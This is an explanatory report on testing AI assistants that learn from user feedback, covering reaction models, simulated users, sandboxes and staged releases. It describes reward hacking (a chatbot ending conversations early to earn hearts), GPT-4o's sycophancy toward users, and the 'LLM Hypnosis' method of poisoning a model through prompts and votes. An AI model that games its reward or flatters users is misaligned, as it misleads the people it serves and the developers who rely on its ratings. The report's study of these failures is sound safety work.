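# Simulated Users and Sandboxes: Testing AI That Learns from User Feedback Before Release

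## How AI systems learn from user reactions, and where this can be rehearsed

Learning from user feedback means training an AI assistant on its users' reactions. An assistant is a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) that converses with people or carries out tasks for them with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Users react by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, adding a heart, complaining, or deleting the code it has just written. The developer can turn these reactions into scores and train the assistant to produce responses that score higher.

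Training an AI assistant on user reactions gives developers feedback from the people the product is for, and more of it than they could pay for. But those people are also exposed to whatever the training gets wrong. Developers and researchers have therefore built ways to rehearse the process before release, using simulated users, recorded conversations or sealed-off computer systems. What they can learn from a rehearsal depends on which parts of the process it copies.

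### Once round the loop

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed one kind of reaction through the full feedback loop on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply and pick a heart, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers took a million replies from the chatbot, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled them 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They over-represented replies with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set, then trained a small language model on it to estimate how likely any given reply is to earn a heart. A model that predicts users' reactions from past reactions is a reaction model.

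The prediction then served as a reward, the number that training tries to raise. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four candidate replies, the reaction model scored them, and the update made replies like the best-scoring one more probable. Predictions were necessary because no user ever saw these candidates. A penalty kept the assistant from changing too much from its original version. Meta then showed the new versions to real users and counted the hearts, which could be used in another round of training.

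The middle step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as trial and error in which the reward alone determines whether a decision was good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training similarly, but with several rewards at once, including rewards for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A model that supplies a reward is called a reward model, and a reaction model is one kind.

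### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Developers have traditionally built reward models from the judgments of paid annotators. An annotator typically reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one using the developer's guidelines. Users have no guidelines, usually see only one reply, want something from it, and mostly do not rate it. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities can differ from users', and that a developer who trains only on annotators' choices will satisfy the annotators instead of the users.

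Some evidence suggests that reward models can learn well enough from ordinary users' reactions. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, without any annotators' comparisons. On a test of whether a reward model can identify the correct answer regardless of style and length, their larger model scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On an older, more general test, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model. With the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many people produced a better model.

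Some user reactions are direct ratings, such as a thumb or a heart. Developers have to infer others from what users do, such as whether they continue the conversation, what tone they take in the next message, whether they come back the following day, and whether they keep an edit to a program. Inferred signals are far more common but harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Because praise is so scarce, a developer who wants positive examples has to guess at them. Peng and colleagues did this by counting a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest.

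Users also tend to mark assistants down for properly refusing dangerous requests, because the refusal annoys them. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of 186,000. Their smaller model preferred the proper refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Han and colleagues found the same bias against refusals in their heart predictions, tried to filter it out with little success, and relied on a separate safety reward to limit it.

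### Reward hacking

A reward computed from user reactions is a proxy for what the developer wants, and training optimizes the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises its reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task better. Meta's use of hearts is an example. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts.

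| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | reference | 0.72% | reference |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The models trained on hearts learned this correlation. The aggressive version was the best of the three when judged by hearts alone, but it began ending conversations before users had finished. When one person typed gibberish several times in a row, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

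A repeated "bye" is easy to spot and does little damage, but flattery is harder to notice. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

### The two parts the user plays

RL researchers call everything outside the learner its environment. The environment does two jobs: it produces the next situation, and it produces the reward. For an assistant in conversation, the user does both. Write *o* for the conversation so far and *a* for the assistant's reply. Then the user supplies

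- the next message, drawn from a distribution P(next message | *o*, *a*), and
- the reward, R(*o*, *a*), through a rating or some other reaction.

A user simulator, a program that stands in for the user, can write the user's messages, react to the assistant's replies, or do both. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used a simulator only to write messages, for at most five exchanges. Two other language models then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The judges were given the simulated user's goal, which the assistant had to work out from the messages. Meta's reaction model only predicts the heart reaction and doesn't write messages. In *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) point out that any reward model trained on human preferences already works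 as a simulator of the user's preferences.

Simulating messages and simulating reward are worth treating separately because errors in them have different effects. If the messages are wrong, the assistant practices conversations that people do not have, whereas a wrong reward means it learns the wrong lesson even when the conversations are realistic.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real users, together with the loss of performance it causes. Suh and colleagues attribute much of it to simulated users being predictable. The usual simulator is a general language model instructed to act as a user (a role-played simulator), and it tends to be cooperative and write tidy messages, whereas real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and lose patience. In a study with 283 participants, an assistant trained against a role-played simulator won 51% of comparisons with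 the version without that training, which is a tie. An assistant trained against a fine-tuned simulator, one trained further on messages from real users, won 58%. The more realistic simulator therefore produced a modestly better assistant, which gives some support to Balog and Zhai's view that a simulator can be useful even if it is far from perfect.

### Where the learning can happen

Testing with simulated users applies real updates to a real assistant, but the messages, the reward or both are simulated. It is the only kind of rehearsal that can run the whole learning loop many times without exposing anyone to the assistant, but it is also fully subject to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the assistant behaves in simulation and how it behaves with real users.

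In replay, the developer takes the opening of a recorded conversation with a real user, removes the old assistant's reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applies this to about 1.3 million conversations. Everything before the new reply is authentic, which is an advantage over role-played simulators. But the person who wrote the opening never sees the new reply or reacts to it, so any reward has to come from a reaction model or some other judge. OpenAI also notes that people may write differently once a more capable model arrives, which would make the old openings slightly out of date.

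A sandbox deals with a separate problem, the effects of the assistant's actions. It is a closed environment where those actions cannot affect real people or systems. Code can actually run and fail there on copies of files, but web pages, accounts and other people's servers need stand-ins. OpenAI, for example, has used a second language model to generate the responses that live tools would have returned. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train the coding assistant of the software company Cursor, reports that simulated computing environments have worked very well for training, but that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. A sandbox without a user therefore leaves the hardest part of the feedback loop untested. Developers can add a simulated user, but the test is then subject to errors in both the simulated user and the sandbox.

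The remaining option is to test on real people but limit how many take part and for how long. In an A/B test, the developer gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their reactions. Everything in the test is real, which is the strongest argument for learning directly from live users, as Cursor does in cycles as short as five hours. But small trials are a problem when the reaction being measured is rare. Meta's test gave each version at least a million prompts, and at one heart per thousand messages, the baseline would get only about a thousand hearts. The 9.7% rise was just distinguishable from chance, with a margin of error running from under 1% to almost 19%. By the same arithmetic, a trial a tenth of the size could not have reliably detected even the 28% rise. A live trial small enough to spare most users may therefore be too small to learn much from hearts, though more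 common signals such as complaints would work better.

### A fixed model and a model that keeps learning

Medical regulators had to deal early with software that changes after approval. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2019, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes by a defined process in two stages. It learns from new data, and then the developer deploys the updated version, after which the same input may produce a different output. (Chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next, so for them "locked" has to mean that the underlying model stays the same.)

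An assistant that learns from its users keeps changing after release. If M₀ is the released model and D₀ is the set of user reactions to it, training M₀ on D₀ produces M₁. Users then react to M₁, and training on those reactions, D₁, produces M₂. A test of the learning process has to show how M₁, M₂ and their successors will behave, which a test of M₀ alone cannot do. This is difficult because M₂ and every later model depend on people's reactions to models that do not exist yet.

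Each version is fixed between updates, so developers can and do test it before release. This helps, but it works less well when each update changes little. Meta's moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline but showed no visible reward hacking, so a reviewer who looked at that version alone would probably have passed it. The trend towards the aggressive version is visible only when the versions are compared. Regulators have begun to ask about how a system is changed as well as the system itself. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to a device in advance, along with how it will validate them, and the agency reviews that plan as part of the original application. In the text published by the European Commission, *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act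 requires developers of high-risk systems that go on learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its own later inputs.

*Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) explains that a learner can't be evaluated in the usual way, by training on one part of the past data and testing on the rest, because a learner running live would have tried different actions and so collected different data. The paper's simplest solution sorts the records into queues, one for each combination of situation and action. When the learner picks an action, the evaluator takes one recorded outcome from the matching queue, and the learner updates itself on that outcome. The test stops when the matching queue is empty. Until then, the learner gets outcomes with the same distribution it would have met live.

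The method suits settings in which the same situations recur, such as the educational game that supplied some of their data. In open conversation, the situation includes everything said so far, and hardly any two conversations match, so the queue would usually be empty at the first step. A simulator would then have to supply the missing reaction. Mandel and colleagues warn that when an evaluator relies on a model of the environment, its errors can grow at least with the square of the test's length, so doubling the length of a rehearsal may quadruple the error. Their guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same, but users change. People who hear "bye" in every other reply may keep sending hearts for it, or they may stop, in which case the habit would fade by itself after a few rounds. A simulator built from old reactions has no data on which of these would happen.

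## The harm that mistakes with real users can do

### Errors made in order to learn

A system that learns by trial finds out that a reply is bad by giving it and getting a low reward. When the reward comes from live users, usually many people have to read the bad reply first, because most readers never react. If a share *r* of readers leaves a rating, and the developer needs *k* ratings to tell a bad kind of reply from a good one, about *k*/*r* people have to see the bad kind. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, ten ratings would take 10,000 readers.

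RL researchers call trying uncertain options "exploration" and efforts to limit its harm "safe exploration". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) equates the risks of exploration with those of releasing an untested system. Earlier, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised ethical questions about systems that autonomously experiment on users. They considered these questions urgent because large populations depend on services such as transport.

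A chatbot can do most of its exploring where users don't see it, as Meta's did with its candidate replies. But users see the finished version, so releasing it is still a trial on everyone who gets it. Because a chatbot's wording varies, the same question may get a sound answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. The comparison with untested systems therefore seems too strong for a developer that checks each version before release, but about right for one that updates directly from live reactions without a check.

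### Harmful replies that users like

Training tends to correct errors that annoy people, since users mark them down. Harmful replies that people enjoy are a bigger problem because training makes them more common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user gave positive feedback after getting the assistant to break its safety rules. A developer who treated all praise as reward would be training the assistant to break those rules again.

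Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less obvious cases in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used automated classifiers to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe case, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs up more often than average. This is a correlation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

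Researchers can answer that question with experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the version published in *Science*.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute that someone had described on an online forum, where members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight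 exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the effect of the flattering replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
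| Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In all three studies, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher and were more willing to use the assistant again. The replies affected their judgment about as much whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. The effects were smallest, though still clear, in the live chat, which was the closest of the three to ordinary use. The flattering model in that chat endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial assistants did without special instructions.

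The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people reacting badly to criticism. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, where chance would give a third. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

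A reward can have less of this bias. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to invite the kinds of reply they were worried about, picking the replies this model scored highest barely changed how common those kinds were. Raw thumbs ratings would probably do worse, but this reward model still doesn't steer the assistant away from such replies.

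### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

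Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

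Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one stays the same. In a simplified formula, training maximizes *R* = *R*_main + *w* × *R*_thumbs. A flattering reply that scores worse on the main reward still gets a higher total if its advantage on the thumbs reward, multiplied by the weight *w*, is larger than its disadvantage on the main reward. OpenAI has not given the weights it used, so how far the thumbs reward alone would have moved the model is unknown.

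The update then went through OpenAI's usual tests. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but by OpenAI's account they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

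*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a clearer warning. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version. The two accounts differ on how explicit the warning was, but agree that OpenAI had one and launched anyway because the numbers were good. OpenAI has since called that the wrong decision. The A/B test was poor evidence about sycophancy in any case, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault was that it tried too hard to be liked.

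OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Full release exposed within days a fault that all the earlier testing had missed, which is a point in favour of learning from live use. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in tone. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users raised the alarm by complaining at once about absurd flattery. Test users' ratings and return visits had looked favourable. Live users were informative here because some of them wrote down what was wrong, and a system that learned only from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have used those complaints.

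OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to

- add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing,
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch, and
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term user satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

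### Users who rate in bad faith

Unlike the users discussed so far, some are insincere, as Microsoft found out early with Tay, an experimental chatbot it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users set out to provoke Tay, it posted racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. By 25 March, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as quoted in Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). The case is weaker evidence about learning from feedback than its fame suggests, because some of the worst messages only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat.

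*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that a single user can change a feedback-trained model for everyone, using only prompts and votes. Because a model's replies vary randomly, the attacker can write prompts that sometimes produce the desired falsehood, then upvote the falsehood and downvote the alternatives. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model more likely to write insecure code.

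The attacker has more influence because honest ratings are rare. If ordinary users rate one message in a thousand, someone who rates every message supplies as many ratings as a thousand equally active people. The attack also breaks none of the product's rules, so a developer has to recognize it from the pattern of votes.

### When bad outputs become training data

A habit that one version of a model picks up can pass to its successors, because developers use models' outputs to train later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward tended to score replies higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds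 of the mentions of goblins.

As training went on, mentions of goblins also increased in replies written without the Nerdy instructions, at almost the same relative rate. Some of the model's outputs then went into the example replies used to train later models. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. The reward was not computed from user reactions, but a habit that users had rewarded could spread in the same way, and flattery would be much harder to search for than the word "goblin".

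A bad version can also affect the next round of data by changing who supplies it. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of risky conversations among those Claude's users had rated rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not establish why, but one possibility they raise is that new models change who uses the assistant and who rates it. If people who dislike flattery leave, the ratings of those who stay will favour flattery more strongly than before, and a developer who looks only at the ratings will think the product is improving.

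### Harm that comes after the rating

Users usually rate a reply within moments of reading it, before they have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages Claude drafted for them in romantic or family matters, then came back regretting it. "It wasn't me," some wrote. These conversations had fewer thumbs up than average, so ratings sometimes reflect delayed harm, but only when the person notices the harm and returns to the same conversation. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief with the assistant's help were rated above average, and most of these users showed no sign of doubting the belief.

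Some harm builds up too slowly to appear in any single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks. Throughout the three weeks, people with the flattering assistant reported feeling more understood, finding it more helpful and being in a better mood after each conversation than people with the neutral one. But over the same period, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group.

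The difference is small, and the flattering assistant did not reduce the time people spent with others. The researchers had also chosen topics in which uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Even so, the result is a problem for learning from user reactions, because a reward computed at the end of each conversation would have favoured the flattering assistant throughout. The researchers needed a comparison group and questions about the rest of people's lives to detect the harm, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and simulated users' ratings provide neither.

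### How many people a mistake reaches

The number of harmful replies that a faulty version produces is roughly

harmful replies = failure rate × messages per day × days until rollback.

A service with 500 million weekly users who send an average of two messages a day receives a billion messages a day. Suppose one conversation in a thousand does harm, which is close to the upper limit that Sharma and colleagues give for severe risk of false beliefs. If each conversation has ten replies and a single reply does the harm, one reply in 10,000 is harmful, or 100,000 a day. GPT-4o's flattering version was in general use for about four days. These are round numbers for illustration, not an estimate of what that update did.

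| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Full release, withdrawn after 4 days | 400,000 |
| Trial on 1% of messages, stopped after 4 days | 4,000 |
| Trial on 1%, stopped after 14 days | 14,000 |
| 14-day trial that misses the fault, then 4 days of full release | 414,000 |

A 1% trial would have to run for 400 days to do as much harm as four days of full release, so a developer can let a small trial run much longer. But a trial only reduces harm if it finds the fault. OpenAI's A/B test did not find the fault in GPT-4o, and the last row of the table is the closest to what happened.

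The old version had failures too, so the harm due to an update depends on how much it raises the failure rate, which may be much less than the rate itself. The formula also counts every harmful reply equally, although some do much more harm than others. A fault that leads to a death once in 100 million messages would cause about ten deaths a day at full release and one every ten days in the 1% trial, where a developer could easily put it down to chance. Staged releases reduce the expected harm from such a fault by exposing fewer people to it, but they don't make the fault easy to find.

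### What a rollback undoes

Restoring an earlier model stops the faulty one from producing more harmful replies. It also removes whatever the faulty model had learned, including anything an attacker had planted, provided the restored version predates the attack. Restoring a model helps less if the earlier version is also faulty. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the late-March version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the same of "the last couple of" updates.

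The training data remains after a developer rolls back a model. Suppose a developer finds a fault in model M₂ and returns to the earlier model M₁. The user reactions D₁ that produced the fault are still stored, and training M₁ on them again with the same reward will probably bring the fault back. The developer has to remove the bad data or change the reward, and also check any later model whose training has already begun, as GPT-5.5's had.

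A developer mostly can't undo what people did because of the model's replies. Changing the model doesn't take back a hurtful message or restore a relationship that someone ended, and a person who came away with a false belief may keep it. After the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told every participant that the AI's stance had been part of the experiment and not a real judgment of them. A company could contact affected users in the same way if it knew who they were.

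The most serious harms are permanent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Some of the cases occurred outside the four days of the April update, and the reporting does not establish how many a less flattering model would have prevented.

Correcting the fault can also hurt people who have grown used to it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at responding to signs of mental illness. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend.

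## Building a simulated user that talks

A test with simulated users needs a program to write the users' messages. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s, at first for spoken assistants that booked flights or found restaurants. The methods differ mainly in how many messages they use from recorded conversations with real people, from none to millions.

### A goal and a stack

In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues at Cambridge University wanted to train a spoken assistant for tourists by reinforcement learning. Training would take around 10,000 dialogues, but collections of recorded dialogues usually held about 1,000, and nobody could record people talking to an assistant that did not exist yet. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* presents their solution, a simulator that needs no recordings.

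Their simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, such as a bar in the town centre, and requests, such as the bar's phone number. The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top. At the start, the program turns each constraint into a statement and each request into a question, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. Every exchange then has three steps.

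1. Each piece of information in the assistant's message can put a new item on top of the stack, such as an answer or a correction.
2. The program deletes duplicates and any question that the assistant has already answered.
3. The program takes one or more items off the top, and these become the user's reply.

The table follows the paper's example, in which a visitor is looking for a central bar that serves beer. Question marks stand for requests.

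| Assistant's move | Change to the stack | Stack before the reply, top item first | Items used in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | none | bar, beer, central, name?, address?, phone?, goodbye | bar, beer |
| Takes this for a wine bar and asks about price | adds "no, beer" and "cheap" | no, beer; cheap, central, name?, address?, phone?, goodbye | no, beer |
| Checks that the user wants beer | adds "yes" | yes, cheap, central, name?, address?, phone?, goodbye | yes, cheap, central |
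| Offers Murphy's on Main Square | removes the questions about name and address | phone?, goodbye | phone? |
| Gives the number | none | goodbye | goodbye |

The original goal did not mention price, so the program adds "cheap" when the assistant asks. The correction goes above that answer on the stack, so the simulated user doesn't answer about price until the next turn. The stack works as a simple memory. It also keeps the simulated user working toward its goal when the assistant's messages make no sense, which is common early in training.

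Chance decides how many items each reply uses and which items the program adds. If the assistant's message contains the pieces of information *m*₁ to *m*ₖ and the user's goal is *G*, then

P(items added | message, *G*) = P(item₁ | *m*₁, *G*) × … × P(itemₖ | *m*ₖ, *G*).

The formula treats each piece of information separately, so it needs few enough probabilities for a person to set them by hand. For example, a designer can decide that the simulated user usually corrects information that contradicts its goal. The resulting simulated user was realistic enough to train an assistant that worked with real people. But the method only suits tasks that a designer can break down into items such as area and price, which rules out tasks like helping someone answer an angry message from their sister.

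### Learning the user's habits from recordings

Statistical simulators estimate the probabilities of user behaviour from recorded dialogues instead of relying on a designer's guesses, so the simulated users vary roughly as the recorded ones did. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management Strategies*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) trace the approach to a 1997 model that predicted the user's next move only from the assistant's last one. Each reply fitted the question before it, but the replies could contradict each other. For example, a simulated traveller could ask to fly from New York and, one question later, ask to fly to New York.

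Later models added a goal or a longer history, but this created new problems. One required its designers to map every route a dialogue could take. Another used several previous turns but had to distinguish about 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, most of which could not have appeared in its data.

A stack stores the relevant history more compactly, but nobody can observe a real person's agenda. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young therefore had their program infer it. Starting from arbitrary probabilities, the program computes which sequences of stacks could have led to what each person said and how likely each sequence is. It then re-estimates the probabilities from those sequences and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle. There were about 10²⁰ possible stacks, so the researchers grouped situations into 20 types and additions to the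 stack into another 20, which left 400 probabilities to learn.

This model was trained on 160 dialogues with 40 people. Its dialogues averaged 3.38 turns, compared with 3.30 for real people and 4.04 for the version with hand-set probabilities. The real dialogues in the comparison came from the same 160 used for training, so the close match is weaker evidence that the model behaves like real people.

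Researchers then built more of the simulator from data. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), Li and colleagues kept the stack but took the simulated users' goals from labelled dialogues with real users. In *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), El Asri, He and Suleman dropped the stack and trained a neural network to choose the user's next moves from the whole dialogue so far. These simulators still produced moves such as "request the address", within a single kind of task.

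### A general model told to play the user

Large language models removed both restrictions. A role-played simulator, which is a general model prompted to act as the user, can write full messages on almost any subject.

The prompt has to supply what the goal and agenda used to. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) builds its prompt from a profile, a goal and background knowledge. The profile, or persona, covers the user's age and other demographics, preferences, personality and habits. The background knowledge is whatever this user could plausibly have read, such as a shop's product pages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also included style rules in the role-play prompts it tested. The model had to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typing errors, without overdoing any of this. The model ends the conversation by outputting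 a special marker when it judges that the user has got what they came for. Most developers also set a maximum number of turns, since the model may never output the marker.

An assistant model told to play a user often doesn't behave like one. Naous and colleagues gave role-played models real conversations and checked whether they would stop where the person had stopped, and GPT-4o almost never did. An assistant is meant to keep helping for as long as someone is there, and its training favours complete, well-organized and obliging replies, which a few lines of instructions don't undo.

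Two other tests by Naous and colleagues show GPT-4o behaving like an assistant when it was supposed to play the user. In the first, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually offered one, even though it was playing the person who wanted to know. In the second, the assistant couldn't answer a question and suggested talking about something else. GPT-4o agreed in more than a quarter of cases, where a real user would probably insist on an answer.

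General models playing the user make an assistant look better than it is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but 82 to 84% when each of three leading general models played the user.

Naous and colleagues' scores on six measures support the claim that better assistants are not reliably better simulators, but not their stronger claim that better assistants make worse ones. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three measures and better on the other three, and the larger of two Llama models also beat the smaller one on only three. In newer work, Phan and colleagues found that the leading general models of 2026 beat every earlier purpose-trained simulator on a broad test of simulation, although the best of those simulators remained ahead at conversation.

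### Training on the user's side of the conversation

A developer can train a model on what users actually wrote instead of asking an assistant to pretend to be a user. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM this way on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They started with 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, many of which came from people pasting the same template repeatedly. One template accounted for 81,196 conversations. Removing the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations, which they divided by user so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets.

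A simulator also needs instructions on what to talk about, and WildChat doesn't record what its users were trying to do. The researchers had GPT-4o read each conversation and summarize the user's intent in one line. They included the general aim but left the simulator to fill in the particulars, because a developer can't steer the simulator towards a task without an intent, and a simulator given a full description merely repeats it.

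Then they turned the conversation round. An assistant learns to predict the assistant's replies from the user's messages, whereas UserLM learns to predict the user's messages from the assistant's replies. If *I* is the intent, *u* a user's message and *a* an assistant's reply, training adjusts the model to raise

log P(*u*ₜ | *I*, *u*₁, *a*₁, …, *u*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

for every user message *u*ₜ. After the last reply, the correct prediction is the marker that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when people leave.

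The researchers trained two sizes of model, with about one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Both worked better when training started from a model that had only learned to continue text than from one already trained as an assistant. The table compares the larger model with GPT-4o playing the role of a user and, where possible, with real people. Most of the comparisons use PRISM, a collection of conversations that UserLM was not trained on.

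| Measure | Role-played GPT-4o | UserLM (8 billion) | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words shared with the stated intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stops where the real user stopped (score out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
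| Keeps to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

UserLM is closer than GPT-4o to the human score in every row that has one. The last two rows have no human score, so they show that UserLM is more stubborn than GPT-4o but not whether it is as stubborn as a person.

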